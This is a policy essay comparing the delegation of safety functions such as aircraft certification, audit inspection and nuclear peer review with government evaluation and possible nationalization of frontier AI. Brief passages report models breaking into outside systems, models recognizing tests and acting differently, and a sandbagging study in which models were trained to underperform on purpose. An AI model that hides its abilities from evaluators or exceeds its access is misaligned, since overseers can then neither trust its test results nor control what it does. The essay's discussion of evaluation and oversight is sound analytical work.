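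FAA (2025) announced that Boeing would again certify some MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, in alternate weeks with the FAA. The agency argued that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. A problem with a bolt behind a finished cabin wall, for example, is hard to find at the end of production. In July 2026 the agency reported "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and on 20 July Boeing regained the power to certify all MAX and 787 aircraft, according to FAA (2026).

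The FAA and Boeing checked the same models from the same production lines in alternating weeks, which allowed a better comparison than anyone has made with airport screeners. But Boeing knew that its performance would decide whether it got the power back, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. Similar findings could also mean that both sets of inspectors miss the same defects.

The FAA has kept a larger role in design approval. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, it stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments and crew alerts (FAA, 2026), which is the kind of work that went wrong in MCAS. The FAA also took over issuing final certificates, a more visible step, but that lasted seven years for the MAX and four for the 787.

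### Auditors after Enron

American companies that sell shares to the public must have outside accountants check their books. When Congress was writing this rule in 1933, senators discussed using government auditors instead. Arthur Carter, who spoke for the accountants, told them that his profession checked the work of companies' own controllers. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

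For almost 70 years the auditing profession largely supervised itself. Its association wrote the auditing standards, and from the late 1970s the big firms reviewed each other. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and found its quality controls adequate. That December Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, went bankrupt after hiding large debts. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half for work other than the audit, so it had a strong reason to keep the client happy.

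Enron's failure was not quite enough to produce a strict law. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, and a tougher one faced resistance in the Senate. In June the telephone company WorldCom admitted to misstating $3.8 billion in expenses. Within five weeks Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, and President Bush signed it on 30 July.

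The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes standards for audits of listed companies and can punish audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Legally the board is a private non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. The government had never inspected auditors in this way, so "taking back" is a loose description here, as it is for airport screening.

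Private firms still perform every audit, and the companies they audit still pay them. The act reduced this conflict of interest by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the same client. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. AI developers will likewise pay the outside auditors they have agreed to hire, but no comparable public body will inspect those auditors' work.

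There is some evidence that public inspection improves private audits. Some foreign governments barred the board's inspectors, so among auditors of US-listed foreign companies, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare those subject to inspection with those who were not. Auditors subject to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, but the comparison is more direct evidence than the airport case offers. The board's inspectors still found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, although they deliberately pick risky audits.

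KPMG also tried to cheat on its inspections. It hired people from the board and used leaked information about which of its audits the inspectors would examine, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. The screeners in San Francisco who knew when undercover testers were coming had a similar advantage. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped under the Senate's rules for budget bills.

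### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had clearly warned the Pennsylvania operators. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny blamed poor training, poor communication and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which it said focused too much on equipment.

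The federal government did not take over nuclear plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although it had a better historical claim to nuclear power than to airport screening. It had owned the country's reactors until a 1954 law let private companies own them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning, and expanded its program of stationing inspectors at the plants. Kemeny's commission also urged the industry to enforce its own standards, and utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta before the end of the year.

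INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to examine how each plant operates. It rates the plant and presents the results to the chief executives in private. The industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs the utility money. INPO also circulates reports of accidents and near misses, which addresses the missing warning from Ohio.

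*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that nuclear utilities cooperated closely, although they competed on reputation, because another serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for all of them. Most utilities were also local monopolies that did not compete for customers and could pass costs on to their own. AI developers may also fear a common disaster, but they compete for the same customers, which makes it harder for them to share their methods and mistakes.

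Rees also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator's power to shut plants down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticized management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the utility's board, and the company's leaders left.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC became stricter over the same period, so the decline cannot be credited to INPO alone. Neither body prevented a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which encourages plants to be frank with it but prevents outsiders from judging its work.

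Three Mile Island shows that a shock to a privately run, safety-critical service does not always lead to public provision. The accident frightened the country and discredited both the regulator and the company, yet the private share of inspection grew.

### How often American towns take services back

Local governments often contract out services such as refuse collection, road repair and ambulances, and sometimes take them back. In *Privatization and Its Reverse* (2004), Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner compared the same local governments' answers to national surveys in 1992 and 1997. On average, these governments newly contracted out 18 percent of their services over the five years and took back 11 percent.

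The balance then changed, and between 1997 and 2002 governments took back 18 percent of services and newly contracted out 12 percent, according to *Beyond the Market versus Planning Dichotomy* (Hefetz and Warner, 2007). This fits the claim by Dunleavy and colleagues that new public management was in retreat, but between 2002 and 2007 the two shares were roughly equal. Towns seem to have been adjusting a mix of public and private provision, which is closer to the critics' view that reform ideas supplement each other.

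In the 2002 survey, officials who had taken services back could give more than one reason for doing so. Almost three quarters cited poor quality and about half cited insufficient savings. Only about a fifth cited strong political support for public delivery, and a similar share cited difficulty in monitoring the contractor. Hefetz and Warner conclude that managers weigh practical results against what citizens want, and move work into or out of government as conditions change.

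Different officials may have filled in the survey in different years, so some apparent reversals could be differences in how they answered. An official whose contractor had caused a scandal might also have cited poor quality, in which case the survey would not show that a crisis led to the reversal. But reversals were far too common for disasters to explain more than a small share of them. Ordinary disappointment with quality and cost probably accounts for most cases in which an American government takes back a service. It also largely explains Network Rail's decision to take over maintenance.

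Crises probably matter more for safety functions because poor quality is harder to see. If nobody collects the rubbish, residents complain within days, and the town can change the arrangement when the contract ends. A weak checkpoint, or a design review that misses dangerous software, may produce no complaints for years. Regular testing can reveal such failures before anyone dies, but the FAA's tests of airport screeners showed that a bad score changes little unless somebody has both the power and a reason to act on it.

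## Bringing AI safety evaluation into government

Britain and the United States already employ people to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, so government does part of safety evaluation without having taken it over. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this testing in Britain. CAISI, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, does it in the United States. Both test models with the developers' permission, and neither can stop a release.

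### What a government evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to a model before its release, because afterwards anyone can try to use whatever dangerous abilities it has. An evaluator who uses the same product as the public measures the model and its safeguards together. To learn what the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards, the evaluator needs a version with them switched off, which normally only the developer can supply.

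CAISI gets its access through voluntary agreements, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older two agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department removed its web page about the three new agreements the same month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’* treats the five companies with agreements as the complete list of top American AI companies, but it leaves out Meta, whose model later broke into another company's systems. UK AISI also relies on agreement, and advertises its "priority access to top models" to recruits; only the European Commission has a legal right to demand access.

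Testers also need secure computers to contain the model and keep thieves out. A government laboratory could make the same kind of configuration error that let Anthropic's models reach real systems. UK AISI has priority access to computing resources. Anthropic has promised to supply computing power for the US government's research, which is useful but means that the government would rely on equipment from a company it examines. Storing details of unreleased models in federal systems would make those systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

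Skilled testers are probably harder to get than computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. CAISI, its US counterpart, had about $15 million in 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer calculated in July that AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff.

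CAISI has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. Its leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

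Good staff still need tests that measure what matters. A quiz on computer security is easy to mark, but it shows little about whether a model could break into a company's computer systems. The developers' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI's tests may be better, or CAISI's findings may have stayed private.

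Finally, an evaluator needs some power to act on a bad result. No developer or federal department has to follow CAISI's advice. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June order against Anthropic, although CAISI's own department issued it. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it is better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The European Commission can take a model off the market but may have too few experts to judge one.

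On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but would mostly let it continue its present work. A House spending rule capped CAISI's funding in the bill at $20 million, while a broader draft would have authorized $100 million.

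### The order of June 2026

The main federal policy on testing models before release is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that works as follows:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
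2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

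Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this process as authority for a compulsory licence. The order also provides no new money. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Warner's failed bill would have allowed 45 days.

Thirty days is probably enough to run tests that already exist. In November, UK AISI needed only four days to test a new OpenAI model on its hardest simulated network. But that network took five months to build, so a month would not be enough to design a comparable test for an ability nobody had expected. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to evade its developer's control, would not be covered unless it was also good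 at hacking.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration has not published the framework itself, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies that the government wanted to test, reviewed a draft.

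In June the administration also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, though it could keep testing and sharing results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by 8 November, three months after the framework was finished.

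CAISI has also moved closer to the president's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press later reported that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

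### The argument over secrecy

There are serious security reasons for secrecy. A report that explains how a model broke into a network, or how testers got around its safeguards, could help an attacker do the same. The pause in CAISI's reports came amid concern in the administration that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Publication can also spoil a test, because developers can train a model on the published questions or release one that scores just below the published threshold.

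The argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. In airport screening, for example, the FAA's combined detection figures hid a decline until GAO examined the separate results.

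CAISI cannot block a release, so publishing its findings is also the closest thing it has to a sanction. A critical public report could alarm customers and give legislators grounds to act. A developer that ignores a secret report risks much less. The US government is more open about car safety, where it crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards.

Much of this disagreement goes away if officials decide separately for each kind of information whether to keep it secret. They have good reason to withhold attack methods, exact thresholds and weaknesses that a developer has not yet fixed. It would help an attacker much less to know which models the government tested, for how long, and whether the developer corrected the problems. The security case for secrecy is weakest for the framework, which the administration did not classify.

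The Federation's article proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the classified tests. These centres have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. But they would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be freer to criticize a developer than to criticize the agency that set the test.

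### The British test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated company network for testing how well a model can hack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range that simulated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built a series of harder ranges, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

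UK AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices experts recommend to real companies. The designers had planted a weakness in the earlier ranges so that they could be solved, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way in that nobody had deliberately left. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, describes this as the purpose of the test.

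The testers ran three OpenAI models without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

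GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. A real security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours, and the public version should refuse many of the necessary steps.

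Twelve successes in a row are enough to rule out luck, but not to show that the model never fails. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so the true rate under these conditions is probably higher than that. The setup error is a bigger source of doubt than the number of runs, because it could have made every run easier.

A test that a model always fails or always passes is a crude measure of progress. Time and cost still separate the two Astra models, since the newer one was almost three times as fast. Results for GPT-6 Astra from Irregular, a private evaluator, look more gradual. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges, up from 14 percent for the older model, and 39 percent on hard ones,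 up from 17 percent. Both evaluators found a large improvement, but in Irregular's tests neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

The British result is good evidence that a government body can do this work well. UK AISI obtained an unreleased model with its safeguards removed and tested it from 10 to 13 November. The findings mattered to every organization with a network, and the NCSC told organizations to reassess their defences. Twelve runs of the model at the median price would cost only about $2,000. Most of the effort went into building the range, which took five months.

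The case is weaker evidence that a government can restrain a developer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, within days of the tests, and UK AISI published its results about two weeks later. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and the tests supported that rating. Nobody yet knows what would happen if UK AISI found a model dangerous and its developer disagreed.

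The test also became obsolete the first time anyone used it. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If experts who work with these models daily misjudged progress by that much, a government would be unwise to fix a particular test in law for years.

### How the work differs from searching passengers

| | Airport screening after the takeover | Testing frontier models |
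|---|---|---|
| Skill | 44 hours in class and 65 on the job | Research experience, often from a developer |
| Pay | About twice what many private screeners had earned | Usually less than developers offer |
| Sites | More than 400 airports | A handful of developers |
| Stability of the task | Rules change from time to time | A hard test can become easy within months |
| How to detect failure | Hide a known object and see whether a screener finds it | No complete list of abilities to look for |

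Pay may be the most important difference for recruitment. In 2002 the government offered airport screeners better wages than the employers it replaced, and it received 1.7 million applications. A government AI evaluator has to recruit from companies that can pay more, so it depends on people who prefer public service or want to do it for a few years.

The small number of sites makes the government's task easier. TSA needed 56,000 screeners, whereas a few hundred good evaluators could probably cover every developer. TSA's first recruitment contract alone cost more than eight times UK AISI's annual budget. Governments therefore have little excuse on grounds of cost for lacking a competent evaluator, although they will not build one quickly with money alone.

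The hardest difference to overcome is that an AI evaluator's failures are harder to detect than an airport screener's. A covert test at an airport works because the tester knows there is a gun in the bag. Tests of a model give much more convincing evidence that it has an ability than that it lacks one. When an evaluator finds no dangerous ability, the ability may be absent, or the evaluator may have looked for the wrong thing or used the model badly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy, but a more skilful tester might have got it to succeed.

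Rare behaviour causes a similar problem. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 records. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the most capable models, so current ones may do better. Mistaking real use for a test is also dangerous, as Anthropic's break-ins showed.

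One way to imitate a covert test is to train a model to hide an ability and see whether evaluators can detect it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, many of them at UK AISI, had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately did badly when tested. A second team could not reliably identify those models. Training the underperforming models on a single correct example brought out their hidden abilities, but the same training sometimes improved models with no hidden abilities, so improvement alone did not prove concealment. Anyone who inspects evaluators could run exercises like this regularly, though a model that had learned to hide its abilities by itself might be harder to catch.

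### Government testers, licensed auditors or inspected companies

A government that wants more reliable evaluation could have its own employees test AI models, license private auditors to test them, or let developers test their own models under close inspection.

Government testers have no product to sell, and they can use classified knowledge of what hostile states and criminals are trying to do. An intelligence agency might know things a private auditor may not, such as which step of making a weapon a terrorist group is stuck on. The government can also act on a result without involving the developer, as the NCSC did when it warned British organizations.

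The danger of bringing evaluation into government is political control. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days and stopped its reports, and a private body would have been harder to silence. The government also buys AI models, and in its dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a model's use. A government evaluator would need a protected director and a duty to report to Congress or Parliament. Without these, it might be as lenient with models the government wants to use as TSA was in judging its own costs.

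Licensed auditors would be better protected from a single hostile administration than a government agency would. They could pay competitive salaries, and several firms working independently might find problems that one agency would miss. For example, Irregular's tests used different tasks from UK AISI's and showed limits that UK AISI's result did not. The broad House draft that would have given CAISI $100 million would also have had CAISI license and oversee such auditors. Developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor, but they would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations.

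A licence alone would not stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, which is also a risk under the White House accord. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund and the clearinghouse could assign the auditors, which would remove most of the incentive to be lenient. This system would still need officials who could recognize a bad audit.

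Company testing under inspection has one advantage over the other two designs: the developer is present throughout training. Several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during internal tests, before any review of a finished product could have caught them. Developers also have the most computing power and know their models best. Boeing's employees kept much of the certification work after two fatal crashes, partly for similar reasons. Inspectors could watch tests as they happen, read the raw results and repeat a sample of the tests without warning.

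But this design requires the most skill from inspectors, who would have to notice when a developer had chosen an easy test or made only a half-hearted effort to get its model to perform well. Inspectors without that skill would end up just checking that the paperwork was complete. The developer would also still have a conflict of interest.

Government testing seems the best choice for a few extreme dangers, especially hacking and weapons, where classified knowledge helps and the British work has already succeeded. Testing by companies under government inspection is more practical for everyday risks and for models still in training. Licensed auditors could add capacity if someone other than the developer assigns and pays them. All three need a core of government experts, so a government that chose private auditors to avoid building its own expertise would soon be unable to judge their work.

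Government evaluators will depend on AI developers for access to models and for experienced staff. If access is by agreement, an evaluator has a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests, even if none threatens to withdraw. A legal right of access, including access to versions without safeguards, would remove that worry. Relying on developers for staff is harder to fix. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may go easy on old colleagues or on a company they hope to rejoin. A waiting period before they could return would reduce the temptation, though it would also deter some good applicants.

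Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that interest in strengthening CAISI might surge after "some scary thing happens". The United States built TSA in the year after 9/11, but it could train a new screener in a few weeks. A government that waited for an AI disaster before hiring evaluators would have to borrow most of them from the developers it was investigating.

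## Bringing frontier AI development into government

During 2026, American politicians, company executives and activists proposed giving the state a share in frontier AI development, or all of it. The proposals range from a 5 percent shareholding to seizing the companies without payment. Governments never delegated the training of frontier models, so any of these proposals would give the state a new role. None had become law by early December.

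| Degree of control | Main example | Who would run development |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | OpenAI's reported offer of 5 percent | The company |
| Half ownership | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | The company, with a public commission voting half the shares |
| Direction | Orders under the Defense Production Act | The company, under government instructions |
| Single project | A "Manhattan Project" for AI | A government body, probably with the companies' staff |
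| Full nationalization | Spencer Ackerman's call for expropriation | The state, as owner |

### Public shareholdings

On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that OpenAI had been discussing a stake with the administration for more than a year.

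The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake. The talks were still very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, and presented the plan as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites a value of about $42.6 billion for the stake, based on the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in March. Divided equally, that is a one-time sum of roughly $125 for each American.

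Investors who spoke to Axios saw the offer as a way to win favour with the administration. Sebastian Mallaby suggested another motive in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. He thinks a government stake would help OpenAI sell shares to the public, because the market would take it as a sign that the government was on the company's side and would send it contracts.

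A stake would also give the government a financial interest in a company whose products it might need to restrict. If delaying a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 percent holding would lose about $4.3 billion. That is a small sum for the federal government, but a president who had promised the public a dividend might still hesitate to order the delay.

The administration's model was its stake in Intel. In August 2025 it converted grants into 9.9 percent of the chipmaker at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. By July 2026 the share price had risen by nearly 400 percent. But the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained money but little control. It was already paying Intel under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, whereas Axios expected a deal with AI developers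 to need a new act of Congress. Neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced a deal by early December.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the government to take a much larger share because he wants it to have control. In June he introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, paid in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI work. Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American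 more than $1,000 a year.

The payment depends on the fund being able to distribute 5 percent of its value, or $350 billion, each year. Companies that spend more than they earn do not normally pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares, and each sale would reduce the public's control.

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that the companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. Because new shares increase the total, a company with 100 shares that issues another 50 would give the government a one-third stake. It would have to issue 100 to give the government half. With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but not pass one alone. In his article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also asks for equal representation on each company's board, which would give the public more influence over daily decisions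 than votes at shareholder meetings.

### Ordering private companies to do the work

The government could also leave a company in private hands and order it to do particular work. The main law for this is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it on 24 February 2026, during his dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, or Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, shows that the answer depends on what the government demands:

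- Priority. The government can make a company fill its orders before anyone else's. Officials use this power regularly, and it is well established.
- Different terms. The government could demand Claude without the contractual bans on certain uses. It would argue that the model was the same product, and Anthropic would argue that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favours the government.
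- Retraining. The government could demand a version of Claude without its trained-in safety limits. That looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly require companies to make products they do not already supply. Anthropic could also argue that the order forced it to express values it rejected, in breach of the First Amendment.

Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* quotes an expert who said either of the last two demands would be unprecedented. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk instead (Lee, Loring and Ryan 2026), so the courts never had to decide the matter. Rozenshtein notes that the threat of an order can be enough, because a company that disobeys one risks criminal penalties.

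The DPA might allow something close to a national project without a change of ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president could compel companies to accept contracts and could reserve the necessary computers through the power to allocate materials and services. Other companies would then be unable to train frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes, however, that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

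Congress has also cut the act back. The original version let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains that most of the remaining powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and that a House bill would have extended them by five years. At least the funding provisions were still in use on 8 October, when the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

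Presidents of both parties have used the DPA for purposes far from war. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that the act has become a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries. A president who can fund a refinery in the name of national defence could easily describe frontier AI as a matter of national defence too, but what the act lets a president demand is a harder legal question.

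### A single project or full nationalization

A single state-led project would bring the country's frontier development under one authority. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at all intellectual tasks. The commission cited competition with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also said it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project, according to Futurism.

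Other researchers have studied such a project without advocating one. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should happen, and proposes ways to make it less dangerous. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think it would carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to build the means to halt frontier development worldwide.

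The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to confiscate AI companies. He argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that a few wealthy men control a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public cannot tell whether they are building something deadly or exaggerating to attract investors. He regards this as a question of sovereignty. Some readers thought his original column called for a bailout, like the generous payments France made for the firms it nationalized in the 1980s. He replied that the owners should get nothing and that the state could use the DPA to take the companies.

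The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a poor choice for a federal takeover of AI companies, because it no longer lets the president requisition property, and even when it did, the government had to compensate the owners. A takeover is also in tension with Ackerman's objection that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, since using a defence law could easily give the security state full control of them.

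A bill in the U.S. Congress mentions nationalization, but only as something to study. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Among other tasks, the program would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

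The rest of the bill concerns evaluation and is much stronger than the voluntary testing that the White House later chose. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in an evaluation program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate had not passed the bill by December 2026.

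### What the Constitution allows

The state can take a company without the owner's consent, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation". Courts usually take this to mean fair market value on the date of the taking, which is the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. This requirement rules out Ackerman's version of expropriation unless the country amends the Constitution or the courts abandon a very old principle.

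The market value of a private AI developer is hard to establish. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) records that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. A government that debated a purchase for those 11 months would have seen the price rise sixfold. Such valuations also come from investors who buy a small part of a company on special terms, so a court might value the whole company quite differently.

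The government could try to copy a model's weights and leave the company intact, but it might still owe the company compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Weights that a company keeps secret probably qualify. A court would then have to estimate how much the company had lost. The loss might be small if the government kept the copy secure and used it only for defence.

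Sanders's bill avoids a purchase price by calling the transfer a tax. Congress has wide power to tax, but opponents would surely argue that demanding half the ownership of a few companies is really a taking. His approach is more likely to survive a court challenge than seizure without payment, though no close precedent settles the question.

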